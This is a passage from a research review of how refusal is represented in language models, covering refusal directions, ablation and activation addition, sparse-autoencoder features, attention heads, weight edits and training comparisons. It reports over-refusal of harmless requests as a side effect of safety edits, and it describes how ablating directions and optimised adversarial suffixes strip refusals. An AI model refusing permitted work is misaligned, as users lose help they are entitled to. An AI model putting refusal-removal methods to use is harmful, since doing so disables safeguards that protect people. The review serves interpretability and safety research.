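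As evidence of a common component, Joad and colleagues report that ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets removed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. However, these figures match the ones in their appendix for other selections of prompts. Directions mixed evenly from the 11 sets removed only 35% to 46% on average. That is still more than most single-set directions removed, but it suggests a considerably smaller common component.

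### Why addition and ablation disagree

Some of the disagreement follows from the geometry. Suppose later layers respond to a direction r₂, while the experimenter intervenes on another direction r₁, and let c be the cosine similarity between r₁ and r₂.

- Adding a·r₁ raises the component along r₂ by a·c.
- Ablating r₁ from the activation b·r₂ lowers its component along r₂ from b to b(1 − c²).

With c = 0.5, adding r₁ moves the activation half as far along r₂ as adding the same amount of r₂ would, but ablating r₁ removes only a quarter of a signal along r₂. In the earlier example, 10·r₂ is (5, 8.66). Ablating r₁ leaves (0, 8.66), which still has a component of 7.5 along r₂. An experimenter can make up for the weaker effect of addition by adding twice as much r₁, but can't strengthen ablation in the same way because it already removes the entire component along r₁.

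Adding directions at high strength therefore makes rather different ones look interchangeable, whereas ablating them makes overlapping ones look separate. Joad and colleagues' choice of strength adds to the first effect, because they picked a strength for each model that would bring refusal of harmful requests to at least 90%.

Addition tests whether a direction is sufficient for refusal, whereas ablation tests whether it is necessary. Both results are consistent with the findings on cones and circuits, in which several signals feed into largely the same later layers.

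### Refusals of harmless requests

The trade-off between refusal and over-refusal concerns refusals that the experimenter induces, and over-refusals that a model produces by itself may work differently. Joad and colleagues subtracted Gemma's average activation on harmless requests it answered from its average on harmless requests it refused. The resulting direction had a mean cosine of only 0.10 with the direction for refused harmful requests. The two should have been much closer if the direction for harmful requests mainly represented refusing. A good part of that direction probably reflects the difference in harm, which other experiments found is represented separately.

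In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found a partial overlap in Llama 3.1 8B, with a cosine of 0.41 at one layer. They gave the model legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about poison gas or judging the sentiment of a violent sentence. The over-refusal direction changed from task to task, and the refused requests lay among the answered requests for the same task instead of forming a separate group.

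Ablating the general refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but had less effect on over-refusals. Joad and colleagues report that over-refusal fell almost to zero in their own ablation test, but Gemma had already answered the harmless requests used in that test, so it had no over-refusals to remove.

### Looking for the common parts with sparse autoencoders

To find out why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that other researchers had trained. An SAE rewrites an activation x as a weighted sum of features, with most of the weights at zero:

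x ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … 

Each z is the strength of one feature, and each d is that feature's direction in the residual stream. A feature is active when its z is above zero.

The researchers scored each feature by how much more often it fired on harmful requests the model had refused than on harmless ones it had answered. A feature that fires on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second scores 0.8. They took the ten highest-scoring features for each set, averaged their directions and added the result to the activations.

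In Gemma, this again raised refusal and over-refusal together. Adding directions built from random features had a much weaker and less regular effect, so the choice of features mattered. The researchers also list random directions among their controls but give no figures for them. Llama's results fit Gemma's pattern less well. With the features for help with crime, Llama refused 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones.

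To find features that the sets share, the researchers listed the 1,000 highest-scoring of 16,384 features in Gemma for each set. At each of three depths, between 878 and 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. Fewer appeared on only one or a few lists, and some of these corresponded to a particular subject or style, such as legal disclaimers or short replies to the effect that the model did not understand.

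The size of this core is doubtful. Khindkar and Povarova report an average of about 91 active features per activation for an SAE from the same release, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that rarely or never fire on these prompts. If many features have a score of zero, the lists may overlap simply because the ranking breaks ties in the same order each time. Comparing sets of prompts that differ in something unrelated to refusal would show how much overlap to expect.

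Removing features gives better evidence for the category-specific part. When Khindkar and Povarova set 250 harm-related features to zero in Gemma, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 55%, while refusals of questions about Gemma itself stayed at 100%. Removing 250 features related to questions about Gemma lowered refusals of those questions to 35%, but refusals of harmful requests only to 95%. Removing random features changed nothing. However, when Gemma stopped refusing questions about itself, a judge model classified many of the new replies as evasive, so the second set of features affects how Gemma declines at least as much as whether it does.

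### Limits of the feature analysis and of the models

An SAE's features depend on its training as well as on the network it describes. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports that SAEs trained on web text could not break down a small Qwen chat model's refusal direction into a few interpretable features, and that training on chat data helped. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* finds that even a different random initialization can yield a substantially different set of features. Joad and colleagues steered Llama 3, according to their model list, but used an SAE trained on Llama 3.1. They describe the SAE and the model as matching, but a mismatch could explain some of the irregular Llama results.

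Feature labels can also mislead. A language model labelled one of Gemma's shared features "Malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" on unsupported ones. This may be a general refusal feature, or it may respond to something else the prompts share. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) warns that such descriptions can fail to predict the effect of changing the feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma 2 features for recognising answerable questions transferred inconsistently to new subjects. This is a particular concern for claims about unanswerable requests.

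Joad and colleagues read the SAE features only at the token just before the reply. By then, the model may have combined several earlier signals into one, so shared features there do not show that it detected dangerous and impossible requests in the same way. Son and colleagues also used activations from the final prompt token.

The three models that Joad and colleagues studied have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are now old. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes the bare refusals of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 as nearly fixed templates, and finds that newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. A single direction may work better on a model with one stock refusal than on one that gives reasons. However, Son and colleagues found the same strong alignment between unsafe and unanswerable requests, and the same lopsided transfer, in two more recent models, so at least that part of the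 pattern is not confined to older models.

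## Strengthening the parts of the network that detect harm and produce refusals

Everything in the residual stream, including any refusal direction, is a sum of vectors that attention heads and neurons add to it. Researchers can therefore look for the heads and neurons that produce this direction and test each one by strengthening or weakening it. This work began in 2024, when Zhou and colleagues traced safe behaviour to a few attention heads and another group traced it to certain neurons. More recent studies also test how these parts depend on one another.

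### What a head and a neuron contribute

Each layer's attention step has several heads that work in parallel. A head assigns weights to the positions up to the current one, takes a weighted average of information from them, multiplies the result, z, by its own output matrix W, and adds Wz to the residual stream. A neuron, a single unit of the MLP, adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, a number that depends only on the residual stream at the current position. A neuron at the end of the prompt can therefore use information about an earlier alarming word only after a head has carried it there.

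To scale a head, researchers replace W with αW. With α = 0 the head adds nothing, and with α = 2 it adds twice as much. Suppose a head adds (1, 2) on a harmful request, which has a component of 2.2 along the earlier direction r = (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the head's output raises this component by 2.2, to 4.4. If the same head adds only (0.1, 0.2) on a harmless request, doubling its output raises the component by 0.22. Activation addition would add the same amount on both requests. Scaling should therefore cause fewer refusals of harmless requests than activation addition does, provided the head responds to harm.

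### Sorting heads and neurons by role

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) applied this idea to six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It used 51 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair differ by a single word. For example, one prompt asks how to make a bomb from everyday items, and the other replaces "bomb" with "model".

To find detection heads, they measured each head's attention from the last token of the prompt to the word that differed within each pair. A head's score is its attention to the harmful word minus its attention to the harmless one, averaged over the pairs.

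To find refusal heads, the researchers let the model answer both prompts and averaged the activations over each reply. At each layer, they subtracted the average for helpful replies from the average for refusals to get a direction. A head scores highly if the vector it writes during refusals has a large dot product with this direction. They scored neurons the same way and called the top ones safety neurons.

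A head counts as a detection head based on where it takes information from, and as a refusal head based on what it writes. Neither score shows that the head affects the reply. The dot product also favours heads with large outputs, which are probably more common in late layers.

For the main experiments, Chu and colleagues selected the top 3% of heads for each role and the top 1% of neurons. When they repeated the selection on random subsets of the pairs, the sets of refusal heads overlapped by 79% to 97% and the sets of neurons by 72% to 91%, depending on the model. This check didn't cover the detection heads.

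### Whether the refusal heads depend on the detection heads

If detection feeds refusal, removing the detection heads should weaken the refusal heads' output, and it did in all six models. Removing the safety neurons also weakened that output in all six, with a larger effect. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads or neurons, averaged over ten draws, made little difference.

The researchers then used activation patching. They swapped only the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts in each pair and measured how much of the normal gap in the refusal heads' contribution the swap accounted for.

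| Model | Harmless output put into the harmful run | Harmful output put into the harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

The effect is clear in both directions in five models, which is good evidence that the refusal heads respond to the detection heads. But most of the gap remains in the first column, so the refusal heads must get much of their signal elsewhere. In Llama-3, the detection heads seem to account for almost none of it.

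The detection heads might also respond to anything unusual or difficult. Chu and colleagues tested this in three models by measuring how much the heads wrote along the refusal direction for other kinds of prompt. In Qwen 3, the heads scored 0.276 on harmful requests, 0.082 on harmless requests that look dangerous, and 0.019 on arithmetic problems, so difficulty alone doesn't activate them.

### What scaling did to the replies

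Five of the six models already gave safe replies to at least 99% of plain harmful requests, which left little room for improvement. A more informative test used harmful requests with an appended string optimised to stop the model from refusing. The table shows the percentage of replies that a guard model classed as safe after the researchers doubled the selected heads, multiplied the neurons' output by 1.5, or did both.

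| Model | Original | Detection heads | Refusal heads | Safety neurons | Both kinds of head | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 72 | 97 | 92 | 96 | 99 | 97 |
| Llama-2 7B | 55 | 68 | 75 | 70 | 87 | 95 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 79 | 65 | 66 | 86 | 87 |
| Guanaco 7B | 6 | 8 | 18 | 22 | 30 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27 | 52 | 46 | 88 | 56 | 89 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 53 | 91 | 88 | 91 | 93 | 100 |

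Strengthening any group of parts raised the safety rate in every model, and strengthening several groups together usually raised it more. Llama-3's result in the first row is odd because doubling its detection heads raised the safety rate by 25 points, yet patching had found almost no path from those heads to the refusal heads. The detection heads may affect the output by some other route, so a successful edit doesn't confirm the circuit it was based on.

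The researchers kept the best combination for each model and optimised new strings against the edited versions. The average safety rate still rose from 43% to about 70%, but Guanaco's rose only from 10% to 18%. In a separate comparison on three models, adding a refusal direction to the activations raised the rate from 62% to 83%, while scaling raised it to 98%.

A reply can be safe without being a refusal. In a mixed sample of 100 replies, one annotator, who did not know which model had written each, judged 68% of the original models' replies and 94% of the edited models' replies safe. The instructions counted incoherent text as safe, so some of the gain could come from garbled replies.

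The edit also made five of the models refuse more harmless requests. On 1,000 harmless requests that look dangerous, their refusal rates rose by between 6.5 and 16.7 percentage points, while Llama-2's fell by 5.2 points from 69.4%. Chu and colleagues call the changes marginal, but Mistral's refusal rate rose from 31.6% to 48.3%. At least in that model, the edit made refusal easier to trigger in general as well as in response to harm.

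Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by about two points. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 10.1 to 10.9 in Llama-3 but from 11.6 to 18.4 in Llama-2. The increase in Llama-2 is a substantial loss that the benchmark scores mostly don't reflect.

Stronger scaling reversed the benefit. When the same share of heads was scaled by the largest factors tested, every model gave safe replies to fewer than 10% of the requests with appended strings. Qwen 3's score on the MMLU exam questions had already dropped from 73% to 43% at much smaller factors. This suggests the edit was damaging the network generally, so the loss of safe replies is not evidence about what those heads normally do.

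### Strengthening a direction through the weights

A second weight edit uses a direction and leaves aside the question of which heads write it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call it Rank-One Safety Injection. They estimate a refusal direction r from 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, then change every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α r w̄ᵀ

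Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. For an internal vector z, the edited matrix writes

W′z = Wz + α (w̄·z) r

The number w̄·z is the average of the entries of Wz. If a layer would have written (5, 5), this average is 5, and with α = 0.2 the edit adds exactly r. If the layer would have written (3, −5), the average is −1 and the edit pushes slightly away from refusal. The method therefore only approximates activation addition, and the formula doesn't guarantee that the edit pushes toward refusal on a given request.

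Strengthening these parts of the network made safe replies to 550 harmful requests more common in nine models with ordinary safety training. The gain was small where the rate was already near 100%, but Yi 6B's rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5%. Compliance with ordinary harmless requests fell by at most 7.2 percentage points, with the largest drop in a model with half a billion parameters. The test didn't include harmless requests that look dangerous, so these figures probably understate over-refusal.

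TruthfulQA scores rose by 0.7 to 2.9 points in all nine models, whereas ablation had lowered them in Arditi and colleagues' models. This makes it more likely that refusing and correcting a false premise rely partly on the same signal.

### Models trained not to refuse

The more revealing test used four models from the Dolphin series, whose developers fine-tune them to comply with requests that other chat models refuse. These models produce few refusals from which to estimate a direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues therefore added a system prompt telling each model to refuse harmful requests, estimated the direction with the prompt in place, edited the weights, and removed the prompt for testing. For comparison, they also edited the weights using a direction estimated without the prompt. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a safe reply.

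| Base of the Dolphin model | Before the edit | Direction estimated with the prompt | Direction estimated without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 | 46.0 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 50.0 | 86.0 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 47.8 |

Almost all ordinary harmless requests still received answers. The researchers conclude that uncensored models retain a latent safety direction, but this is hard to reconcile with their statement that the system prompt artificially introduces a refusal subspace that would otherwise be absent.

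The experiment shows that two abilities survived the fine-tuning. The system prompt was the same for harmful and harmless requests, so the difference between their activations must come from the model's own ability to tell them apart. And since the edited model refused without the prompt, its later layers could still turn a push along the direction into a refusal. The fine-tuning had apparently weakened the link between the two. The last column is consistent with this. A direction estimated without the prompt would mostly reflect harm, and strengthening it made three of the four models less safe. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model seems to have kept some of the link.

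However, the surviving abilities may not come from refusal training. A model that follows instructions can refuse when told to, and even base models have a similar harm signal. Comparing the model with the same network before the uncensoring would help separate what survived from what the model would have learned anyway.

### One layer or many

Chu and colleagues find detection heads mainly in early and middle layers and refusal heads in later ones. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* describes a similar order, in which the middle layers detect harm and the change that accompanies refusal then keeps growing into the late layers. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) instead finds the most influential refusal heads in the lower layers of a reasoning model, but it uses "refusal head" in a different sense because it chose heads by their attention to an empty reasoning section.

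An informal 2026 experiment tested whether refusal depends on any one layer by comparing three ablations in Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests. The first took the direction computed at the most effective layer and removed it throughout the network. The second removed each layer's own difference in means from that layer. The third did the same but skipped the most effective layer. Judged by phrase matching, the model complied with 97%, 97% and 98% of the requests, respectively. The experimenter concluded that no single layer is necessary and that refusal is spread redundantly across layers.

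The third ablation is a weak test of this. The spared layer writes to the residual stream, but the ablation at the next layer removes most of what it wrote if the two layers' directions are similar, as they probably are. Sparing one layer should therefore make little difference, whether or not refusal depends on that layer. All three conditions were also close to the maximum, leaving little room for a difference. A better test would ablate one layer or a few and measure how much refusal the others restore. The experiment also used one model, had no random direction for comparison, and relied on a phrase list that counted some compliant replies as refusals.

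### When other parts compensate

Removing a part of the network may change little even if that part contributes to refusal, because another part may do the same thing. If either of two attention heads is enough to trigger refusal, removing just one will have little effect, so researchers have to remove both to see that they matter.

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, found a pattern of this kind in Phi-4-mini. People judged 33 replies to harmful requests in each condition. Without intervention, all 33 were refusals. Suppressing the head that best met Frank's criteria for triggering refusal left 32, and suppressing five heads in the same layer left 30. Suppressing ten heads across several layers left only 8. Suppressing a different group of 26 heads left 14, so the number of heads cannot explain the result. In Gemma 2 2B, though, a similar intervention across layers barely changed refusal,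 either because other parts compensated or because the chosen heads mattered less there.

Methods that select heads by how much they directly contribute to refusal could easily miss an important one. Frank found that in Qwen 3 8B, the head with the best evidence of triggering refusal ranked 292nd of 1,152 by its direct effect on the output, but removing it weakened five of the six later heads he tested.

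Chu and colleagues argue that their circuit is not redundant, because removing even a small share of its top-ranked parts sharply reduced safe replies to requests with appended strings. The rate of safe replies fell from 75% to 2% in Llama-3, but only from 54% to 40% in Llama-2. However, they removed the parts as a group, along with any backups among them, so the result is compatible with a good deal of redundancy within the group.

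Inserting a signal can reveal parts that removal misses when routes run in parallel, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains. This may be why, in all six of Chu and colleagues' models, putting the output from the harmful run into the harmless run had a larger effect than the reverse. Scaling up can miss parts too, because doubling the output of a backup head that normally adds nothing has no effect.

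Other parts of the network can also start compensating after the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer during factual recall, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual heads across model sizes and families, though the repair was incomplete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds these backup heads by removing the main heads first and then searching the rest. The method depends on knowing the main heads, and it became less accurate as the researchers added unrelated heads to that set.

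Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler account, in which the compensating parts do not switch on at all. They varied the strength λ of the main signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and found that the contribution E of many later parts followed a straight line:

E = b + γλ

Here b is a constant, and a negative γ makes the part a counterweight, meaning it pushes against the main signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Suppose a head adds 5 towards refusal and a counterweight with b = 0 and γ = −2 takes 2 away, for a total of 3. Removing the head also reduces the counterweight's contribution to zero, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5, and the head looks less important than it was.

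They tested 81 later parts in four models on a task of judging statements true or false. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the much smaller GPT-2 Small, on a task of working out which name completes a sentence, seven of the ten attention heads they could test also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. They did not test refusal, so it is unknown whether refusal has such counterweights. Yin and colleagues found a small share of heads in reasoning models that work against refusal, and these are natural candidates. Measuring them while varying the harm signal in steps would show whether they respond in proportion to it or only when something else fails.

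## The same tests on models trained in different ways

If ablating a direction stops a chat model from refusing, that doesn't show whether refusal training produced the direction or the model already had it from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. To find out what refusal training added, researchers have to run the same test on a base model, on checkpoints (versions saved during training), or on copies of one model trained with different safety data.

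Comparing finished chat models from different companies is a poor substitute. *Refuse without Refusal* notes that the developers of the released models it tested don't disclose their safety data or training process. One of these models, from Mistral, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, and outsiders can't easily trace this to any part of its training.

### Three accounts of what training adds

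Refusal training could create a mechanism that the base model lacks. It could instead connect parts the base model already has, so that a representation of harm starts to trigger the ability to write refusals. Or the connection may already exist, and training only lowers the amount of harm needed to trigger a refusal.

The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model refuses whenever

g · h > t

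where h is the strength of its harm signal, g is how strongly later layers respond to that signal, and t is a threshold. With g = 1 and t = 8, the model answers a request with h = 6. Lowering t to 5 makes it refuse, but so does raising g to 1.6. In both cases the model now refuses every request with h above 5, so refusal rates can't tell the two changes apart. An intervention can. If the log-odds of a refusal are g·h − t, adding one unit of harm signal raises them by g, and researchers can compare this increase before and after training.

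The table shows what each account, in its pure form, predicts for a base model.

| What training does | Adding the chat model's refusal direction | Adding a harm direction |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a mechanism | No refusals | No refusals |
| Connects existing parts | Refusals | No refusals |
| Lowers a threshold | Refusals | Refusals, with the same g as in the chat model |

### Base models that already refuse

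Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction active in base models and assumed that base models don't refuse. But later in 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues found in *Base LLMs refuse too* that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both the base and chat models refused about 3% of harmless requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that newer base models refuse 29.5% to 97.5% of direct harmful requests. The direction in a base model could therefore be a signal to refuse, which weakens one argument that it represents harm.

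Kissane's team also applied directions from the chat models to the base models. Adding them made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but also made them refuse harmless ones. Ablating them in small Qwen and Gemma 2 base models removed nearly all the refusals those models had produced without intervention. This is hard to explain under the creation account, since the base models already responded to the directions.

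The third model, LLaMA 1, behaved differently. Its base version refused about half of the harmful requests, often in short, blunt statements, and ablation didn't stop these refusals. Adding a direction computed from the base model often produced what the researchers call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims that it doesn't understand or can't help.

Training data may explain the difference. Meta collected LLaMA 1's web text before the release of ChatGPT, whereas the text used for Qwen and Gemma 2 could contain ChatGPT's refusals. Commenters on the post added that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data and that Qwen's developers had probably included instruction data. A base model trained on such data has arguably already had some refusal training. But ChatGPT's refusals can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia, which was trained on a public dataset from before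 ChatGPT, still refused 13% of harmful requests.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the reverse transfer, applying the base model's refusal direction to two trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

| Model | Harmful requests: unchanged / own direction ablated / base direction ablated | Harmless requests: unchanged / own direction added / base direction added |
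|---|---|---|
| Base | 21 / 17 / – | 1 / 59 / – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 99 / 79 / 99 | 1 / 100 / 85 |
| Final chat model | 98 / 1 / 95 | 0 / 100 / 8 |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the final chat model, and its cosine similarity with the directions from both trained models was very low. The study concludes that training changes the refusal direction. In the same kind of transfer, a truthfulness direction worked about as well as each model's own, so the method can detect a direction that survives training.

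This is consistent with Kissane's result. The base model refused only a fifth of the harmful requests, so its difference-in-means direction probably reflects harm more than refusal. A chat model's refusal direction can work in a base model that is able to refuse, even if the base model's own direction is different.

The top right cell of the table is evidence about whether training connects harm to refusal or lowers the threshold for refusing. Adding the base model's own direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. If that direction mostly represents harm, then harm already triggers refusal in the base model, and the explanation that training only connects the two is wrong for this model. But the direction also partly represents refusal, because the base model refused some of the requests used to compute it. A cleaner test would compute the direction only from harmful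 and harmless requests that the base model answers, and compare its effect on the refusal log-odds before and after training.

### Opening words in a base model

Supplying the first words of a base model's reply can also reveal behaviour the model already has. In October 2026, *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* reported this test on Olmo-3-7B, using the 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests in XSTest. The model generated eight replies to each request, and a classifier judged refusal and harmfulness separately.

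| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful replies to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "Okay" after a blank line | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| "Okay" on the same line | 38.2% | 9.2% | 42.5% |

When its reply was started with "I'm sorry", the model refused unsafe requests in all but seven of roughly 1,600 replies. It also tended to refuse safe requests, such as a question about stopping a Python process. The classifier's input included the supplied words, which may have slightly inflated the count of refusals. Starting the reply with a blank line and "Okay" instead made the model refuse more selectively, closer to the behaviour of the trained Olmo 3 versions. The model then typically reasoned about the request before answering or refusing.

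One reading is that selective refusal exists before refusal training and only needs the right opening. Even with no opening, the model refused unsafe requests about ten times as often as safe ones, so it must have distinguished them somehow.

A competing explanation is that an opening merely selects a kind of text. Olmo's pretraining data includes documents with paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and the apology moved the model's activations closer to those it produces on such documents. "Okay" after a blank line moved them towards written-out reasoning, which often begins with that word in Olmo's data. The word's meaning can't explain its effect, because "Okay" on the same line made harmful replies more common. In two Qwen3 base models, the blank-line version also lowered refusal of unsafe requests.

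An experiment confirmed that training data can make an opening effective, though only for mathematics. After a model was retrained with "chicken" in place of "okay" in part of the training data, starting a reply with "Chicken" raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark to 37.2%, compared with 2.4% in a model trained on the unedited text.

The idea that an opening selects a kind of text is enough to explain why an apology leads to refusal, because documents that open with an apology usually go on to refuse. It doesn't fully explain selective refusal, where the model refuses some requests and answers others after the same opening. The model could still have learned to make that distinction from reasoning examples that end in refusals. Retraining it without those examples would show whether selective refusal depends on them.

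For mathematics, reinforcement learning changed the model's output probabilities mainly at the first two tokens, where it made the useful opening more probable. If refusal training worked the same way, much of its effect would be to make a refusing opening more likely on requests where the base model already gives one a fairly high probability, which would resemble lowering the threshold for refusal. Researchers could check this by comparing each request's refusal log-odds before and after training. A lower threshold would raise the log-odds of all requests by about the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

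### The same base model, trained differently

Comparing checkpoints seems to be a simple way to see when a refusal direction appears. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) ran the same ablation on five published checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The base checkpoint refused few of the harmful requests, and ablation changed little. The four later checkpoints refused nearly all of them, and ablation reduced refusals in each, though less straight after supervised fine-tuning than after preference training. The table for Llama 3.1 shows the same pattern. With its own direction ablated, the model still refused 79% of harmful requests straight after supervised fine-tuning, but the final chat model refused only 1%.

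The result for the base checkpoint is weak evidence that later training created the refusal mechanism, because a model that rarely refuses has few refusals for the intervention to remove. Adding the direction from a later checkpoint to the base checkpoint would be more informative. Successive checkpoints also differ in their data and training objectives, so this comparison isn't enough to attribute the change to any one stage.

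Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by training each of three base models separately with three methods. They measured harmful replies to 420 plain and disguised requests, and refusals of 250 harmless requests that look dangerous. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful replies, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning | Preference training |
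|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

In every model, plain supervised fine-tuning led to more harmful replies and more refusals of harmless requests than the other methods did. If the methods had only moved a threshold on one harm signal, those with fewer harmful replies should have had at least as many refusals of harmless requests. At least some of the methods must therefore have changed which requests the model treats as a reason to refuse. However, the over-refusal figures come from phrase matching, which could miss refusals worded as reasoning, and preference training used a different selection of examples.

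Each training method also produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. Training with written reasoning gave the most distinct direction in all three models.

Labunets proposes a reason why a single direction often controls refusal so well. For a refusal that begins with token k, the gradient of the first-token loss with respect to the final activation is

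gradient = −w_k + (average of the output vectors of all tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities)

where w_k is the output vector for token k. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so towards w_k. If every refusal starts with the same word, every example pushes the final activation towards the same vector. Labunets measures the concentration of the target words by their stable rank, which here equals one divided by the share of the most common first word. It is 1 if every refusal begins with "I", and 4 if four openings are equally common.

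To test this, Labunets trained copies of the OLMo chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The training refusals for each copy began with between 1 and 16 different first words, and Labunets compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the questions. When the openings were more varied, the activations were less concentrated and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals. The wording of the training examples can evidently shape the refusal mechanism. But the copies started from a model that could already refuse, so the experiment doesn't show how that model's original mechanism arose.

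Other work suggests that training can add refusal directions to those a model already has. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) identified directions at different stages of its own training method. In each of three final models, four to six of these directions, each added on its own, still brought compliance with harmless requests below 80%.

Models that refuse equally often can also respond differently to further training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the total. In one version, these tokens were safety text, including harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of those drafts. In another, they were ordinary web text. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two versions refused about equally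 often. Identical preference training on general data then reduced refusal of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the web version and 24.0 in the safety version.

The safety text gave this protection only when it came last in the data order. One possible explanation is that both versions crossed the refusal threshold on the same requests, but the safety version crossed it by a wider margin. Measuring refusal log-odds before the preference stage could test this.

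### Safety data in pretraining

Some developers now put safety examples into pretraining itself, which makes the distinction between a base model and one trained to refuse less clear. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested base models before any fine-tuning and found that adding safety reflections to the pretraining text cut the attack success rate from 9.89% to 2.92%, or to 1.01% in a second version. It also reports that SafeLM, an earlier model with safety built into its pretraining, refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style.

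*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of pretraining help a model keep refusing after a refusal direction is removed. It compares six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and four widely used open models on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

| Pretraining data | Refusal of harmful requests after the intervention |
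|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Only text rated safe | Fell |
| Safe text, plus unsafe text rewritten as educational material | Fell for many requests, from the highest starting rate |
| The same, plus labels marking harmful content | Changed little |
| The same rewritten mix, plus refusal dialogues | Fell less |
| All of these ingredients | Stayed high, with the smallest change |

Refusal of harmless requests stayed low throughout. The researchers conclude that combining ingredients spreads safety signals more widely through the network, and that training on refusals alone is fragile. The experiment did not test the second claim, because no version used refusal dialogues without the filtered and rewritten text.

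To check the scoring, two people labelled the replies of all 20 systems (ten models, each with and without the intervention) to ten of the requests. They agreed on 195 of 200 replies. ChatGPT-5's refusal counts correlated with theirs at about 0.98, compared with about 0.75 for phrase matching, so the main results use ChatGPT-5 as judge. Several smaller judges did worse, and two models labelled nearly all of their own family's replies to harmful requests as refusals, including ones that ChatGPT-5 counted as answers. The scoring measured only refusals, so a reply counted as an answer might still contain nothing harmful, for example if the model had learned little harmful material.

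Some versions may also have resisted because the intervention removed the wrong direction. Qwen3 lost no refusals in this study, yet Winninger's ablations removed many from small Qwen3 models. Adding the same direction during harmless requests would help test this. If that didn't make the resistant versions refuse, their refusals would have survived because the direction had little to do with refusal in those versions.

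## How it is tested whether an intervention has been undone

The experiments in the earlier sections compare a changed model with the original, so researchers need a way to restore the original. A claim that a change has been undone can mean three things, each of which needs its own test: the parameters have their old values again, the model gives its old outputs again, or it produces those outputs by the same mechanism as before.

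| Claim | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same parameters | Compare every stored weight with a saved copy | A change that acts on activations, or text left over from the intervention |
| Same outputs | Compare output probabilities on fixed prompts | Differences on other prompts, or a different route to the same outputs |
| Same mechanism | Repeat the original intervention and compare its effect | A second mechanism that the intervention doesn't reach |

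The claim about parameters is the strongest. With the same weights, software and input, a network performs the same computation, so its outputs and mechanism are also the same. Matching outputs or a matching mechanism doesn't guarantee that the weights match.

### Comparing the weights

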